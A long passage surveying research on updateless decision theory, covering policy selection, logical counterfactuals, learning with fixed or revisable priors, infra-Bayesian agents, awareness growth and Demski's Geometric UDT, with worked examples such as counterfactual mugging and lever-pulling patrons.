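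Demski calls the method a "dirty trick" because it needs a carefully chosen *f* and gives no insight into how to choose it. He also thinks it fails at Troll Bridge however slowly *f* grows, because the early stage will eventually find the proof that crossing is disastrous. He hadn't checked this argument in detail, and a commenter doubted it. The method also doesn't let an agent keep thinking about which policy to use, because it locks in the early choice.

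The trick offers a partial substitute for logical counterfactuals. Demski suggests that an agent inside a decision problem can go back to a stage when it didn't know what it would do, condition on each policy from there, and so recover most of what someone outside the problem would see. Different early stages give different answers about what would follow from each policy, and he doesn't think any of them is the correct one.

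A few months earlier, Demski had done nearly the opposite in *An Approach to Logically Updateless Decisions* (2017). He assumed that the agent already has good logical counterfactuals and asked whether they are enough. They aren't enough in the logical mugging, because an agent that knows the digit is even can correctly see that paying won't make it odd.

The agent looks at a long sequence of similar problems, such as muggings on consecutive digits of pi. With a reward of $10,000, always paying earns about $4,950 per round, because roughly half the digits are odd. The agent follows one strategy until another's average is better by more than a small amount ε, then switches. Demski proves that the agent's long-run average comes within ε of the best strategy's, provided each strategy's average converges and the effects of early mistakes eventually fade.

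The agent doesn't need an early stage of ignorance, because it acts as though it didn't know which problem in the sequence it was facing. But someone has to choose the sequence. If it contains only the even digits, paying loses $100 every time, so the agent refuses, even though the mugging it faces is the same. Demski compares the sequence to UDT's prior. So even a complete theory of logical counterfactuals wouldn't tell an agent which logical facts to be updateless about.

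### What should the agent update on?

Martín Soto worked on this problem with Demski in 2023. *Martín Soto CV* lists a technical report on the work, *Logically Updateless Decision-Making*, with Demski and Alex Appel as co-authors. They used logical inductors so that the agent would keep learning mathematics as it made decisions. By Soto's account, this only made it clearer that such an agent faces a trade-off, and that what to update on is a free parameter of the theory.

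Knowing the digit of pi may help the agent in many situations it can't foresee. But if the agent lets the digit affect its actions, it stops cooperating with the version of itself that would have found a different digit. If the digit were useful only for answering a quiz host's question, the agent could commit to using it only there. Usually, though, it can't predict where information will be useful or harmful.

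An agent can't avoid the problem by learning everything first and then deciding what to use. If that decision depends on what the agent has learned, it has already updated. If it doesn't, the agent is being updateless and may ignore something important. A reader of *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* suggested adding a still earlier stage to choose how the early stage chooses. Soto answered that he and Demski had tried extra stages, which gave more protection from harmful information but made the earliest stage's decisions sillier. He considers the general problem unsolvable, although some choices may work well for the kinds of agent that actually exist.

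Soto defines a decision procedure as updating on a piece of information if changing that information would change some of its actions. An updateless commitment is a commitment not to update on certain pieces of information, and which pieces to include is a free parameter. If there are three pieces, *p*, *q* and *r*, there are eight possible commitments, one for each subset the agent could ignore. Ignoring the empty set leaves the agent free to update on everything, and ignoring the full set means it updates on nothing. Ignoring only *p* is neither more nor less updateless than ignoring only *q*, since each allows an update that the other rules out.

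This definition of "updateless" is stricter than the one behind UDT. The agent with Dai's urn changes its answer after each ball, so by Soto's definition it updates, even though all its answers follow a policy chosen using its prior. Yudkowsky has objected to describing updateless agents as afraid of information, because they can learn anything and respond as their earlier selves would have wanted. Soto agrees, but says the prior still has to determine which information may influence which actions, and may do so badly.

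The definition also depends on what the agent would do if a piece of information were different. We can test this for an observation by feeding the agent's program a different input, but supposing a different value for a digit that the program calculates itself is a logical counterfactual. Soto says the answer then depends on the observer, and he assumes one fixed view of which computations affect which others. His definition is therefore clear for empirical updatelessness, but it still needs a theory of logical counterfactuals to cover the logical kind.

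The rules of a problem can sometimes determine what an agent should update on. Suppose Omega looks at a random bit. If the bit is 0, Omega asks the agent for $1. If it is 1, Omega pays the agent $2, provided the agent would have paid had the bit been 0. Before deciding, the agent may look at a second bit, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 and matches the first 75% of the time. Omega holds this second bit fixed when it works out whether the agent would have paid.

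Paying regardless of the second bit is worth ½ × $2 − ½ × $1 = $0.50. If the second bit is 1, a policy of paying is worth ¾ × $2 − ¼ × $1 = $1.25. If it is 0, paying is worth −$0.25 and the agent should refuse. Looking at the second bit first and paying only if it is 1 is therefore worth $0.625 on average. The agent gains by updating on anything that stays the same in the predictor's hypothetical, and then choosing a policy for the rest. This rule has no free parameter, but the agent has to know what the predictor holds fixed, and for logical facts that may again depend on how Omega edits the agent's code.

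### Updating on computations but not on observations

In reply to Soto, a LessWrong commenter argued for an obvious compromise, which is to update on every calculation but on no observations. Such an agent never has a reason to avoid thinking clearly, and it still cooperates in the Newcomb-like problems people are likely to face. It loses money in logical muggings, but these seem rare. If the agent expects one, it can commit itself beforehand, perhaps by building another agent, much as an EDT agent can sign a contract before the coin toss.

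Soto objected that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of fact. He cited the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who argued that no statement is true purely by meaning or purely by observation. The commenter replied that a designer can draw the line by specifying a prior over universes and a channel for observations. Whatever comes through the channel is then an observation, and whatever the agent works out internally is a computation. Someone else added that logical and empirical uncertainty differ in principle, since unlimited computing power would remove only the first.

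This reply makes the rule precise, but it can still give odd results. Suppose the agent learns Omega's digit from a pocket calculator. The display is an observation, so the agent pays. If it then does the same calculation in its head, it refuses. The result of a coin flip can also count as logical rather than empirical. In a deterministic universe, the laws of physics and the starting conditions fix how the coin lands, so an agent that knew both could calculate the result. Whether a fact is empirical therefore depends on what the prior leaves open. Soto himself was willing to set this objection aside because it might not matter in practice.

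Soto was more worried about other agents. If everyone gave up the advantages of ignoring logical facts, he would gladly do the same, but some might keep them and exploit those who always update on what they work out. He was thinking of bargaining, where parties may race to commit before thinking about each other. The commenter asked for a realistic case in which logical updatelessness helps in bargaining, since Soto's own examples seemed to show it causing disasters. Soto had no time to answer in that exchange, but he argued that binding oneself in advance is a weak remedy, because the agent has to choose the commitment before it has thought much about the problem. The commenter accepted the loss in exchange for a usable theory.

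The compromise is worse than the rarity of logical muggings suggests, because an agent that follows it also does badly in agent simulates predictor. It calculates the prediction, updates on the result and takes both boxes. That problem requires only a predictor that understands how the agent reasons and has less computing power than the agent, which is easier to imagine than an Omega that rewards people according to false arithmetic. The agent also remains unstable in the tiling sense. Before calculating a digit, it would want to bind itself to pay rather than leave the choice to its later self.

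Empirical updatelessness can be enough by itself when the rules of a problem specify each policy's payoff and the only hidden facts are chance events such as a coin toss. The agent can then finish every calculation before the toss without losing anything, because nobody's behaviour depends on what it would have done if the arithmetic had come out differently. Any real agent must update on some calculations to compare its policies, so empirical updatelessness is closer to existing practice than full logical updatelessness is. It is not enough when other parties respond to how the agent would act on the results of its own reasoning.

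## Evidence from learning theory: can an agent with a fixed prior learn?

An updateless agent can still act on what it observes, as Dai's urn showed. Yudkowsky thinks a rational agent should never want to stay ignorant, unless some perverse agent is willing to lose something to punish it for learning. But as Soto pointed out, the agent still has to use its prior to decide in advance which actions may depend on which observations, and it may decide badly.

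### How a prior can trap an agent

Suppose an agent pulls lever A or lever B once a day. Its prior gives 99% to a world where a lamp is white, A pays $10 and B pays nothing. The other 1% goes to a world where the lamp is blue and the payoffs are reversed. The best policy is to pull A if the lamp is white and B if it is blue. If the lamp turns out to be blue, an updateless agent pulls B despite that world's low prior, just as an ordinary Bayesian would.

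We can add a patron to the white world. The patron can predict the agent and pays it an extra $100 a day if it would pull A under a blue lamp.

| Policy | Daily income, white lamp (99%) | Daily income, blue lamp (1%) | Value under the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pull A | $110 | $0 | $108.90 |
| Follow the lamp | $10 | $10 | $10 |

The lamp is blue. An updating agent concludes that there is no patron, pulls B and earns $10 a day. The updateless agent also concludes that there is no patron, but it pulls A because that is the better policy under its prior. It earns nothing, and will still earn nothing in ten years, because its plan was already to pull A if the lamp was blue.

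This is counterfactual mugging with a biased coin. If 99% was a sensible estimate, anyone who would pay Omega should also pull A. If the patron was a wild guess that the agent made before it had thought much, the agent loses out every day because of it. One reader of Soto's argument objected that an updateless agent should do at least as well as an updating one, since "update like a Bayesian" is one of the policies it can choose. That is true according to the agent's own prior, but it doesn't help if the prior is bad. Soto compares such agents to gamblers who maximise expected wealth. They stake too much on being right, and gamblers who follow the more cautious Kelly rule tend to outlast them.

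Updating doesn't guarantee that an agent recovers from a bad prior either. If the prior gives the truth zero probability, no amount of evidence will raise it, and under some perverse priors an agent's beliefs get further from the truth as it sees more evidence. But at the levers, a 1% prior on the truth and one clear observation were enough for the updating agent and not for the updateless one, so some researchers want to let the agent revise the prior itself.

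### When information does harm

Decision theorists have a standard result on why learning is worthwhile, the value-of-information theorem. Let *x* be the state of the world, which has probability distribution μ, let *y* be the agent's action, and let *f*(*x*, *y*) be the resulting utility. Then:

$$\max_y \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\big[f(x,y)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\big[\max_y f(x,y)\big]$$

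On the left, the agent picks one action without knowing *x*, while on the right it learns *x* first. So free information never lowers expected utility, and raises it whenever the best action depends on *x*. Without the patron, an agent that can't see the lamp pulls A, which is worth 0.99 × $10 = $9.90 a day. An agent that can see the lamp expects $10, so looking is worth ten cents a day.

A plan made in advance can do just as well as a choice made on the spot. If *g* is a policy that assigns an action to each *x*, then:

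$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\big[\max_y f(x,y)\big] \;=\; \max_g \, \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}\big[f(x,g(x))\big]$$

This is why the Bayesian and the updateless agent behaved alike before the patron arrived.

Both formulas assume that μ and *f* stay the same whatever the agent plans to do with the information. Predictors break this assumption. The patron makes the income in the white world depend on *g*, so an updating agent expects $10 a day if it looks at the lamp and $108.90 if it wears a blindfold. It would pay up to $98.90 a day to avoid looking. The updateless agent can look and pull A anyway, so it gains nothing from a blindfold.

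### A version of UDT that can learn

Most discussions of UDT assume that the agent has a prior over worlds that respond to its policy. Diffractor's series of forum posts *UDT1.01* (2024) argues that this assumption hides most of the difficulty. An agent might make ten choices between two actions, with a yes-or-no observation between consecutive choices. It could then face 1,023 different histories, so it would have 2¹⁰²³ policies, or about 10³⁰⁸. If the world can react to the whole policy in any way, just describing the world takes more numbers than that. UDT 1.1 uses all of this information to make its choice, and the prior has to supply it at the start.

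No method could do well in every such world, because for any policy there is a world that rewards only that policy and punishes all others. Learning theorists handle this kind of problem by restricting the set of worlds and looking for a method that eventually does well in each one that remains. Such a method will also do well under any prior over the restricted set.

Diffractor's main restriction is local affineness. In a locally affine world, making an action more likely in one situation changes the chance of each observation by an amount that doesn't depend on what the agent would do in other situations. With this restriction, describing the ten-choice world takes about four million numbers. Many other worlds are approximately locally affine for small changes to a policy the agent already expects to follow.

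With this restriction, we can also measure how much a choice in one situation influences events in another. If switching the action changes the chance of an event by 3 percentage points, the influence is 0.03. As a rule of thumb, an agent does what is best in its present situation if the prior probability of reaching that situation is greater than its choice's influence on other events. If the influence is greater, the agent follows the earlier plan. In the lever example, the blue lamp had a probability of 0.01, but the response to it determined whether the patron paid in a world with a probability of 0.99.

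Even in a locally affine world, the best action here can depend on what the agent does elsewhere. Diffractor's Surprise Game is a small example. An agent can take a safe 0.5 points or fight a monster, which is worth 1 if the monster is unprepared and 0 if it is prepared. The chance that the monster is prepared equals the agent's probability *p* of fighting. The expected score is

$$0.5(1-p) + p(1-p) = 0.5 + 0.5p - p^2,$$

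which is highest at *p* = ¼, where it is 0.5625. An agent could search all policies for this maximum, but that is too expensive in larger problems. Diffractor suggests asking only whether fighting slightly more often would help. It would if *p* is below ¼, so an agent that expects to fight less often than that fights, and otherwise it plays safe. If its predictions about itself are accurate, they settle near ¼, and it ends up fighting about a quarter of the time.

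UDT1.01 applies the same idea to an agent that hasn't finished its calculations. Diffractor distinguishes plannable observations, for which the agent can write down a response in advance, from unplanned ones. The agent can plan for a white or blue lamp, but it can't fully plan for the results of its own calculations, because choosing the plan also takes calculation. The same difficulty arose with logical facts. When a plannable observation arrives, the agent uses whatever it has worked out by then to estimate how making each action slightly more likely would change expected utility overall, and takes the action with the largest gain.

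These estimates may differ between earlier and later stages of the agent, so it uses the beliefs of the most recent stage that could still have made a commitment and hadn't yet seen how things turned out. That is the present stage for ordinary effects on the future, the stage in the desert for a driver who has already decided whether to rescue the agent, and the stage just before the coin landed for Omega's reward on tails. The agent weighs these effects against each other, so it can break an old commitment, such as a promise made when one life was at stake, if keeping it would now endanger the world.

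The agent also doesn't need to know exactly how its policy helps. It might have found that refusing to reveal secrets tends to help, without being able to say in which situations. Tracking only the effects on expected utility cuts the four million numbers to about two thousand, but the total still grows exponentially with the number of steps. Grouping similar situations might fix that, but Diffractor doesn't know a principled way to do it.

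According to Diffractor, mixing a little UDT1.01 into whatever algorithm an agent currently runs in some situation helps at least as much as mixing in a little of any other algorithm. The proof of this optimality result needs assumptions that Diffractor calls concerningly strong. Diffractor also couldn't get a logical inductor to supply the beliefs UDT1.01 requires. Only five of the ten planned posts in the series have appeared, and the algorithm was planned for the eighth. UDT1.01 is therefore still a sketch, though it makes the worry about bad early commitments precise enough to calculate with.

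### Traps

A trap is a mistake that the agent can't undo. Suppose one of two buttons provides an income for life and the other kills the agent, and nothing indicates which is which. Whichever button the agent presses first kills it in one of the two possible worlds, so no method does well in both. Guarantees about learning therefore require that traps be absent, or rare enough that experimenting is worth the risk.

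Predictors can create traps for an updateless agent even when no single action is fatal. For example, a world might reward one exact policy and punish any departure from it. If the agent's prior gives this world enough weight, the agent may follow that policy forever. Evidence against this world doesn't change that, because the policy being judged includes how the agent responds to the evidence.

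Diffractor thinks a belief that no evidence can refute should have only limited influence on what an agent does. Local affineness helps to limit it. If choices in a great many situations each had a large effect on the chance of the same event, some policy would push that chance above 1. So concern about any one event can dictate only a limited amount of the agent's behaviour. However, a patron who offers a new gift every day could still trap the agent without breaking this condition, because each gift is a separate event. Diffractor accepts that an agent may defer to its past self forever in histories that it considered very improbable, and the blue lamp is one such history.

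Information can also be a trap, since an agent can't always undo the effects of working something out. Soto reports unpublished work by Diffractor on updateless policies that aren't too hard to compute and do well in the long run. The work assumes there isn't too much information that the agent would be better off not learning.

### Replacing the prior with a set

Bayesian guarantees for an agent with a fixed prior usually require that one of its hypotheses be exactly true. An agent that is part of the world can't meet this requirement, because a complete model of the world would have to include the agent itself. Infra-Bayesianism, which Kosoy and Diffractor introduced in 2020, removes the requirement. As Kosoy explains in episode 14 of the podcast AXRP (2022), the agent holds a set of probability distributions and chooses as though an adversary will pick the worst one for it. This lets a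 hypothesis describe part of the world and leave the rest open.

This could free the agent at the levers. Suppose it puts no probabilities on the two worlds and looks only at the worst case. Always pulling A could earn it nothing, while following the lamp guarantees $10, so it follows the lamp. If there was a 99% chance of a patron, it has given up a policy worth $108.90 a day for one worth $10.

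The infra-Bayesian way of updating also keeps the agent faithful to its earlier plan. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write the basic step as

$$(\lambda\mu,\; b) \;\mapsto\; \big(\lambda\mu L,\;\; b + \lambda\mu((1-L)g)\big)$$

Here μ is one of the distributions over complete histories, λ is its weight, *b* is a constant, *g* is the value of each history, and *L* is 1 for histories that fit the observation and 0 for the rest. A Bayesian discards the histories that the observation has ruled out, but this rule adds their expected value to *b*.

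In Nesov's version of counterfactual mugging, the prize is $10,000. The coin lands heads, and the agent considers a policy of paying. The heads branch keeps its weight of one half, and *b* becomes ½ × $10,000 = $5,000. The policy is worth ½ × (−$100) + $5,000 = $4,950, the same as before the toss, so the agent still wants to pay after updating on the coin. To calculate this, it has to know what its policy would have led to in the branches that didn't happen.

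### Which Newcomb-like problems can it handle?

In an AXRP interview (2021), Kosoy said that infra-Bayesianism basically solves Newcomb's problem, counterfactual mugging and the other problems that led people to invent UDT. A later post, *formalizing newcombian problems with fuzzy infra bayesianism*, shows how. Each hypothesis represents the predictor's prediction as a guess about the agent's policy. If the agent's action contradicts the guess, that branch ends and its probability disappears. The adversary chooses the guess to maximize the agent's expected loss, and a branch that has disappeared adds nothing to that loss.

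For counterfactual mugging, the post rescales the outcomes to a loss of 0 for winning $10,000, about 0.99 for breaking even and 1 for paying $100.

| Agent's policy | Loss if the guess is "pays" | Loss if the guess is "refuses" | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay on heads | 0.5 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Refuse on heads | 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In each row, the correct guess is the worst case, so the agent compares 0.5 with 0.99 and pays. It never has to suppose that its own algorithm returned a different output, because the prediction is another unknown fact about the world.

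The method also gives the best policy in XOR blackmail, where EDT does badly. A house has a 1% chance of termites, which would cost $1,000,000. A blackmailer who can predict what the owner will do sends a letter demanding $1,000 only if either the house has termites or the owner will pay, but not both. A policy of paying costs 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990 on average, and a policy of refusing costs $10,000. The infra-Bayesian agent refuses, whereas an EDT agent pays because, once the letter has arrived, paying is evidence that there are no termites.

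An agent with a fixed prior can fail to learn the best policy in transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor. An agent that would take both boxes on seeing the million never sees it, so it learns to expect an empty box. Its policy differs from the best one only in a situation that never arises under its own policy, so it can't learn from experience that the best policy does better. The post calls a problem pseudocausal if every inferior policy differs from the best one in at least one situation that can arise under the inferior policy. If the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake, the problem becomes pseudocausal, and after enough rounds the best policy is to leave the $1,000. The post proves that in pseudocausal problems, an agent that cares enough about future rounds gets arbitrarily close to the lowest possible loss.

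Kosoy doesn't regard the exception as a defect, because an agent should drop a hypothesis when it sees something the hypothesis rules out. An agent that sticks to its plan even then is, on this view, too updateless. Kosoy would make pseudocausality one of the conditions for a fair problem. That seems reasonable for an agent that has to learn from experience, but it means giving up the verdict that Yudkowsky and Soares defend in the perfect-predictor case.

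One critic objected that the method's users build in the result by excluding the cases where the prediction is wrong, so that the agent behaves as though the prediction were right. Kosoy replies that the important comparison is between agents that learn. Ordinary reinforcement learning, in which an agent adjusts its behaviour according to the rewards it gets, can fail to find the best policy in repeated Newcomb-like games, while an infra-Bayesian learner provably finds it if the game is pseudocausal. This is a good answer for repeated games, but it gives less support to paying Omega in a one-off game, where the agent has to have the right hypothesis from the start.

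In 2025 Kosoy restated the approach as "disambiguative decision theory" and proved that it agrees with FDT in a somewhat wider class of problems, provided they are repeated often enough. Oddly, adding the same amount to every loss can change what the agent chooses, because branches that disappear always count as zero.

### Recent results

Learning theorists measure a method by its regret, the total amount by which it falls short of a target. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) gives upper and lower bounds on regret for an agent that repeatedly chooses among options whose results are each described by a set of probability distributions rather than a single one. The paper leaves the extension to reinforcement learning open.

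In *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, Appel and Kosoy (2025) supplied a version of that extension. In a standard setting with finitely many states and actions, their agent's regret over *T* episodes grows roughly as √*T*, so its average regret per episode tends to zero. The best previous bound grew as *T*^(2/3). A single "action" in their framework can be a whole policy for an episode, which allows for predictors that respond to policies. But regret is measured only against the best result the agent could guarantee in the worst case, and their algorithm isn't computationally efficient.

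Aryal and colleagues built the first working infra-Bayesian learner. In their version of Newcomb's problem, the boxes hold $1 and $10, and the agent follows the best policy, leaving the $1 whenever the predictor is more than 55% accurate. But Aryal and colleagues had told the agent the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it had nothing to learn.

Another experiment tests the effect of a bad prior. One lever pays 1 point 70% of the time, and the other pays 1 point 30% of the time. In risky worlds, the lever that pays more often also has a small chance of losing the agent 1,000 points. The Bayesian agents start with a definite probability of being in a risky world, while the infra-Bayesian agent doesn't assign one and prepares for the worst. All the agents in the table choose whichever lever currently looks best to them.

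| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Median regret | Catastrophe rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian with a 99% prior on risk | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Bayesian with a 1% prior on risk | 609.6 | 65% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 39.6 | 0% |
| 1% | Bayesian with a 1% prior on risk | 0.4 | 1.5% |

The Bayesian agent with the wrong prior did terribly even though it could update, because it kept pulling the dangerous lever before it had learned enough to stop. So bad priors are dangerous for updating agents too when the world contains traps. The infra-Bayesian agent avoided this by being cautious, but in mostly safe worlds its regret was about a hundred times that of a well-informed Bayesian. Its regret bounds still grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and the software handles only small problems without multi-step planning.

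## Proposals to let an updateless agent revise its prior

Infra-Bayesian agents avoid relying on a single prior, which might be bad. Other proposals give the agent a single prior but let it replace that prior. Demski's *A Defense of Open-Minded Updatelessness* (2024) motivates this with a repeated version of counterfactual mugging. The coin lands the wrong way, Omega asks for $100, and the agent pays. A week later Omega asks again, based on the same toss, and it will keep asking every week forever. If the coin had landed the other way, Omega would have given the agent $10,000 for every week in which the agent would have paid after losing the toss.

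As in Nesov's original puzzle, each payment is worth $4,950 under the prior, so an updateless agent never stops paying. Demski assumes that every dollar matters equally and that the agent discounts the future, which keeps the totals finite. If Omega tossed a new coin every week, an agent that paid would soon be rich. With a single toss, it has lost $10,000 after a hundred weeks and will never get anything back. Demski expects many people to feel foolish by then, and to feel worse if Omega uses a fixed digit of pi.

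Some of Demski's readers did not share his intuition. One remarked that the case is much like meeting Omega once and agreeing to a recurring payment. Demski conceded that the example mainly persuades people who already share his intuition, and he now prefers another, Lizard World. In this example, an agent's prior gives a 50% chance of being born among lizards who admire updating and richly reward anyone whose policy is to update everywhere else. The agent knows it is on Earth, but it still refuses to pay Omega because the lizards would have rewarded a policy of refusing. The lizards have the same effect as the patron who paid for pulling lever A.

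UDT therefore pays Omega only if nothing else in its prior matters more, and a prior broad enough to learn from will contain many strange worlds. One reader suggested that worlds rewarding an action might cancel out worlds punishing it. Demski agreed that he had overstated the problem, but doubted that everything would cancel.

His simplest remedy is a condition he calls Eventual Learning. At time *t*, the agent applies UDT using a prior already updated on its first *f*(*t*) observations, where *f* grows without limit. Suppose it updates only on the first half of its history. If it first hears about Omega's coin in week 60, it still pays in week 100, but by week 120 it has updated on the coin and stops paying. If Omega tosses a new coin each week, the agent always pays, because it has not yet updated on the latest toss.

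One objection is that an agent that expects to update later has a reason to bind itself now. Demski replied in 2024 that nobody had a tiling theorem for UDT either, but that reply became much weaker a year later, when he and his colleagues sketched such theorems. He has a better argument about where priors come from. Suppose designers want to give a UDT agent the human prior and have narrowed it down to two candidates, and the agent could find out which is right by studying people. If it stays updateless between the two, it may choose a policy that is catastrophic according to the right one, so the designers would want it to update on this question. Demski thinks people are in the same position, since they are still working out which prior they endorse.

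### Becoming aware of a new possibility

A prior can also be wrong because it leaves out a possibility. *Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) considers agents that commit early, perhaps in a race to commit before others, and later think of a possibility they had never conceived, which philosophers call awareness growth. A closed-minded agent ignores the new possibility and keeps to its plan. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had at the start if it had been aware of everything it is aware of now, then follows whichever policy is best under that prior among those still available.

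The example is a game of Chicken, in which each of two drivers either dares or swerves. Alice plays against a predictor that moves first, after predicting her response. She gets 0 if it swerves and she dares, −1 if it dares and she swerves, and −10 if both dare and crash. A normal predictor swerves if Alice would dare even after it dares, and otherwise it dares. A "crazy" predictor dares regardless. If the prior probability of a crazy predictor is *c*, always daring gives Alice an expected −10*c*. Swerving whenever the predictor dares gives her −1, which is better if *c* is above one tenth.

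Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She plans to always dare, which she values at 0, and then she sees the predictor dare. If she is closed-minded, she dares too, and they crash if the predictor is crazy. If she is open-minded, she sets a new prior. If she thinks crazy and non-crazy predictors deserved equal prior probability, always daring was worth −5 and swerving −1, so she swerves.

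Ordinary updating could not have raised the probability of crazy predictors above zero, because Alice had given all her probability to normal ones. Open-minded revision can also lead to a different action than updating does. Suppose Alice's new prior gives crazy predictors a probability of only 5%. Under that prior, always daring has an expected value of −0.5, which beats −1, so she dares. She does this even though she can be sure she is about to crash, since a normal predictor would have swerved against this policy. An agent that updated on the predictor's move would swerve whatever its prior had been.

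Open-mindedness can hurt Alice when the predictor is normal. If the predictor foresees that she will swerve once she thinks of crazy predictors, it can dare in order to make her think of them, and she gets −1 instead of 0. Macé and colleagues define a second version, in which the agent keeps its old prior whenever revising it would let someone exploit the agent in this way. Under that version, Alice always dares in this game, even if she now thinks that half of all predictors are crazy. They show that no rule can always be both unexploitable and optimal under the revised prior, and they prefer optimality.

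They also list reasons why an open-minded agent might want to make itself closed-minded. Staying open-minded might take more computation or lead it to beliefs it doesn't now endorse, or other agents might treat it worse because its policy is harder to simulate. The tiling theorem for UDT 1.1 doesn't rule this out, because it assumes the prior never changes.

### What fixes the new prior?

Macé and colleagues take the rule for setting priors as given. Philosophers and economists have looked for one, and the best-known candidate is reverse Bayesianism, which requires the agent to keep the ratios between its old probabilities when it adds a new possibility. This rule doesn't specify how much probability the new possibility should get, and Anna Mahtani found a case where it goes wrong. You are staying with Bob, a tenant, and hear someone singing in the shower. You think the singer is equally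 likely to be the landlord or Bob, so the probability that the singer is a tenant is also one half. Then you realize there may be a second tenant. If "Bob" and "a tenant" must keep their old ratio, they stay equally likely, and the second tenant gets a probability of zero.

In *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, Pettigrew (2024) tries to extend six arguments for ordinary updating to awareness growth. The arguments agree about ordinary updating, but they disagree once extended. Some allow any new beliefs, some place only a weak constraint on the agent's plans for revising, and some, in certain cases, require the agent to keep all its old probabilities. Part of the difficulty is that the worlds described by the old prior don't specify how the agent's awareness will grow, so the agent can't use that prior to calculate which response is best.

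Pettigrew himself thinks a prior has authority only while the agent continues to see the world through it. A new possibility can end that authority, and the agent may then set a fresh prior over the larger list of possibilities and update it on all its evidence. The first of these steps is very close to what Alice does. But Pettigrew thinks no norm determines when a prior loses its authority, so his account permits Alice to start again without generally requiring it.

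He does describe one case where an agent has to change how it assigns probability. If it keeps all its probability on an incomplete list, it will accept bets that can lose money and can't win any. Alice, still certain that her predictor is normal, would pay £1 for a bet that returns £1 if it is normal and nothing if it is crazy. This gives her a reason to assign crazy predictors some probability, but her decision depends on whether that probability is above one tenth, which the betting argument doesn't establish.

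Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, likewise find no general sense in which a change of this kind can be "conservative", so the old prior doesn't determine the new one. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, thinks that philosophers have merged two steps, revising the list of possibilities and then assigning probabilities to them. He thinks the first step needs a theory before anyone can state a rule for the second. Schipper (2025) gives a more precise procedure, in which the agent has several priors, with a degree of confidence in each, and acts on the one it trusts most. When it becomes aware of something new, it extends all of them by reverse Bayesianism and adjusts its confidence in each, which may change the prior it acts on. However, the degrees of confidence are a further prior that somebody has to choose.

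In a comment on *Open-minded updatelessness*, the writer of an earlier post on commitment races called the reconstructed prior "fishy" and argued that other agents could manipulate it. Someone might act crazy just so that Alice adds crazy opponents to her prior and gives way to them. Her only protection is that she doesn't update on the behaviour. The reply was that Alice would also have swerved if she had known about such opponents from the start, so she does no worse than a fully aware agent with the same prior. That is right if the new probability reflects how common crazy opponents really are. But if Alice follows a rule such as giving equal shares to every kind of opponent she can think of, a bully gets half her prior just by making her aware of it.

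Expected value also can't settle whether to revise. Under Alice's old prior, always daring is worth 0 and revision can only hurt her. Under the new one, with equal probabilities, revising is worth −1 and refusing to revise is worth −5. Each policy is best under the prior that produced it, so the case for open-mindedness must assume that a prior which takes more into account deserves more trust. That seems plausible as common sense, but it is an extra principle that UDT doesn't contain.

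An agent could reduce the problem by thinking more before it commits. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, prove that examining one's options in more detail has positive expected value under broad conditions. One condition is that the agent doesn't expect an option to look better or worse on average afterwards. In their example, an arborist and a baker fight over a rare orange until they realise that one wants the seeds and the other wants the rind. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) models an agent who knows that she has overlooked something but can't say what. She gives each action a probability of producing a surprise, and puts a single value on whatever follows from abandoning her present beliefs. An agent deciding how firmly to bind itself could use similar numbers, though the value would be little more than a guess.

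### Bargaining between hypotheses

*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) gives an explicit rule for choosing a different prior. In its main example, an AI thinks people are equally likely to want the universe filled with puppies or with rainbows, and it will learn which within seconds. If each hypothesis assigns value only to what happens in the world where it is true, UDT makes whatever people turn out to want. But a hypothesis may be a "nosy neighbour", which also assigns value to what the AI would have done in the other world. If both hypotheses are nosy and rainbows are worth slightly more per world than puppies, UDT makes rainbows in both worlds, even after learning that people want puppies.

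His solution is to let the hypotheses bargain. If they can't agree, the AI does what an updating agent would do, so this policy is their fallback. Otherwise it chooses the policy that maximises the product of their gains over the fallback, a rule known as the Nash bargaining solution:

$$\pi^* := \operatorname{argmax}_{\pi} \; \prod_i \big(\mathbb{E}_i(u \mid \pi) - \mathbb{E}_i(u \mid \pi_0)\big)$$

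Here *i* runs over the hypotheses, Eᵢ is the expected value according to hypothesis *i*, and π₀ is the fallback. The product of two losses is also positive, so the rule has to exclude policies that do worse than π₀ under any hypothesis.

With Demski's numbers, no trade between the hypotheses is possible, because any gain for one is a loss for the other, so the AI stays with the fallback. Trade becomes possible if the trade-off between puppies and rainbows differs between the worlds. Suppose that in the world where people want puppies, the AI can make puppies worth 20 or rainbows worth 100, and in the world where they want rainbows, it can make puppies worth 50 or rainbows worth 60. One hypothesis counts only puppies and the other only rainbows, but each counts them in both worlds.

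| Policy | Value to puppy hypothesis | Value to rainbow hypothesis | Expected value at 50–50 | Product of gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always make rainbows | 0 | 160 | 80 | Excluded, puppies lose 20 |
| Make what people want (fallback) | 20 | 60 | 40 | 0 |
| Make what people don't want | 50 | 100 | 75 | 30 × 40 = 1,200 |
| Always make puppies | 70 | 0 | 35 | Excluded, rainbows lose 60 |

UDT always makes rainbows. Geometric UDT makes each thing in the world where it is relatively easy to make, which does better than updating under both hypotheses. Dividing a world between puppies and rainbows wouldn't raise the product. An ordinary UDT agent would choose the same policy as Geometric UDT if its prior gave puppies a probability between about 55% and 83%. Demski calls such a prior "fair", in contrast to the AI's original "honest" 50–50 prior.

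A reader objected that if people's values are nosy, they should want rainbows everywhere, since that has the highest expected value by their own estimate. Demski replied that people want what is best by their true values, whichever those are, and that Geometric UDT is better by those values. It is certainly better than updating, but it isn't always better than UDT, because if people do want rainbows, it gives them 100 when they could have had 160. Choosing it means accepting a lower expected value in return for a guarantee that the AI won't ignore the right hypothesis altogether.

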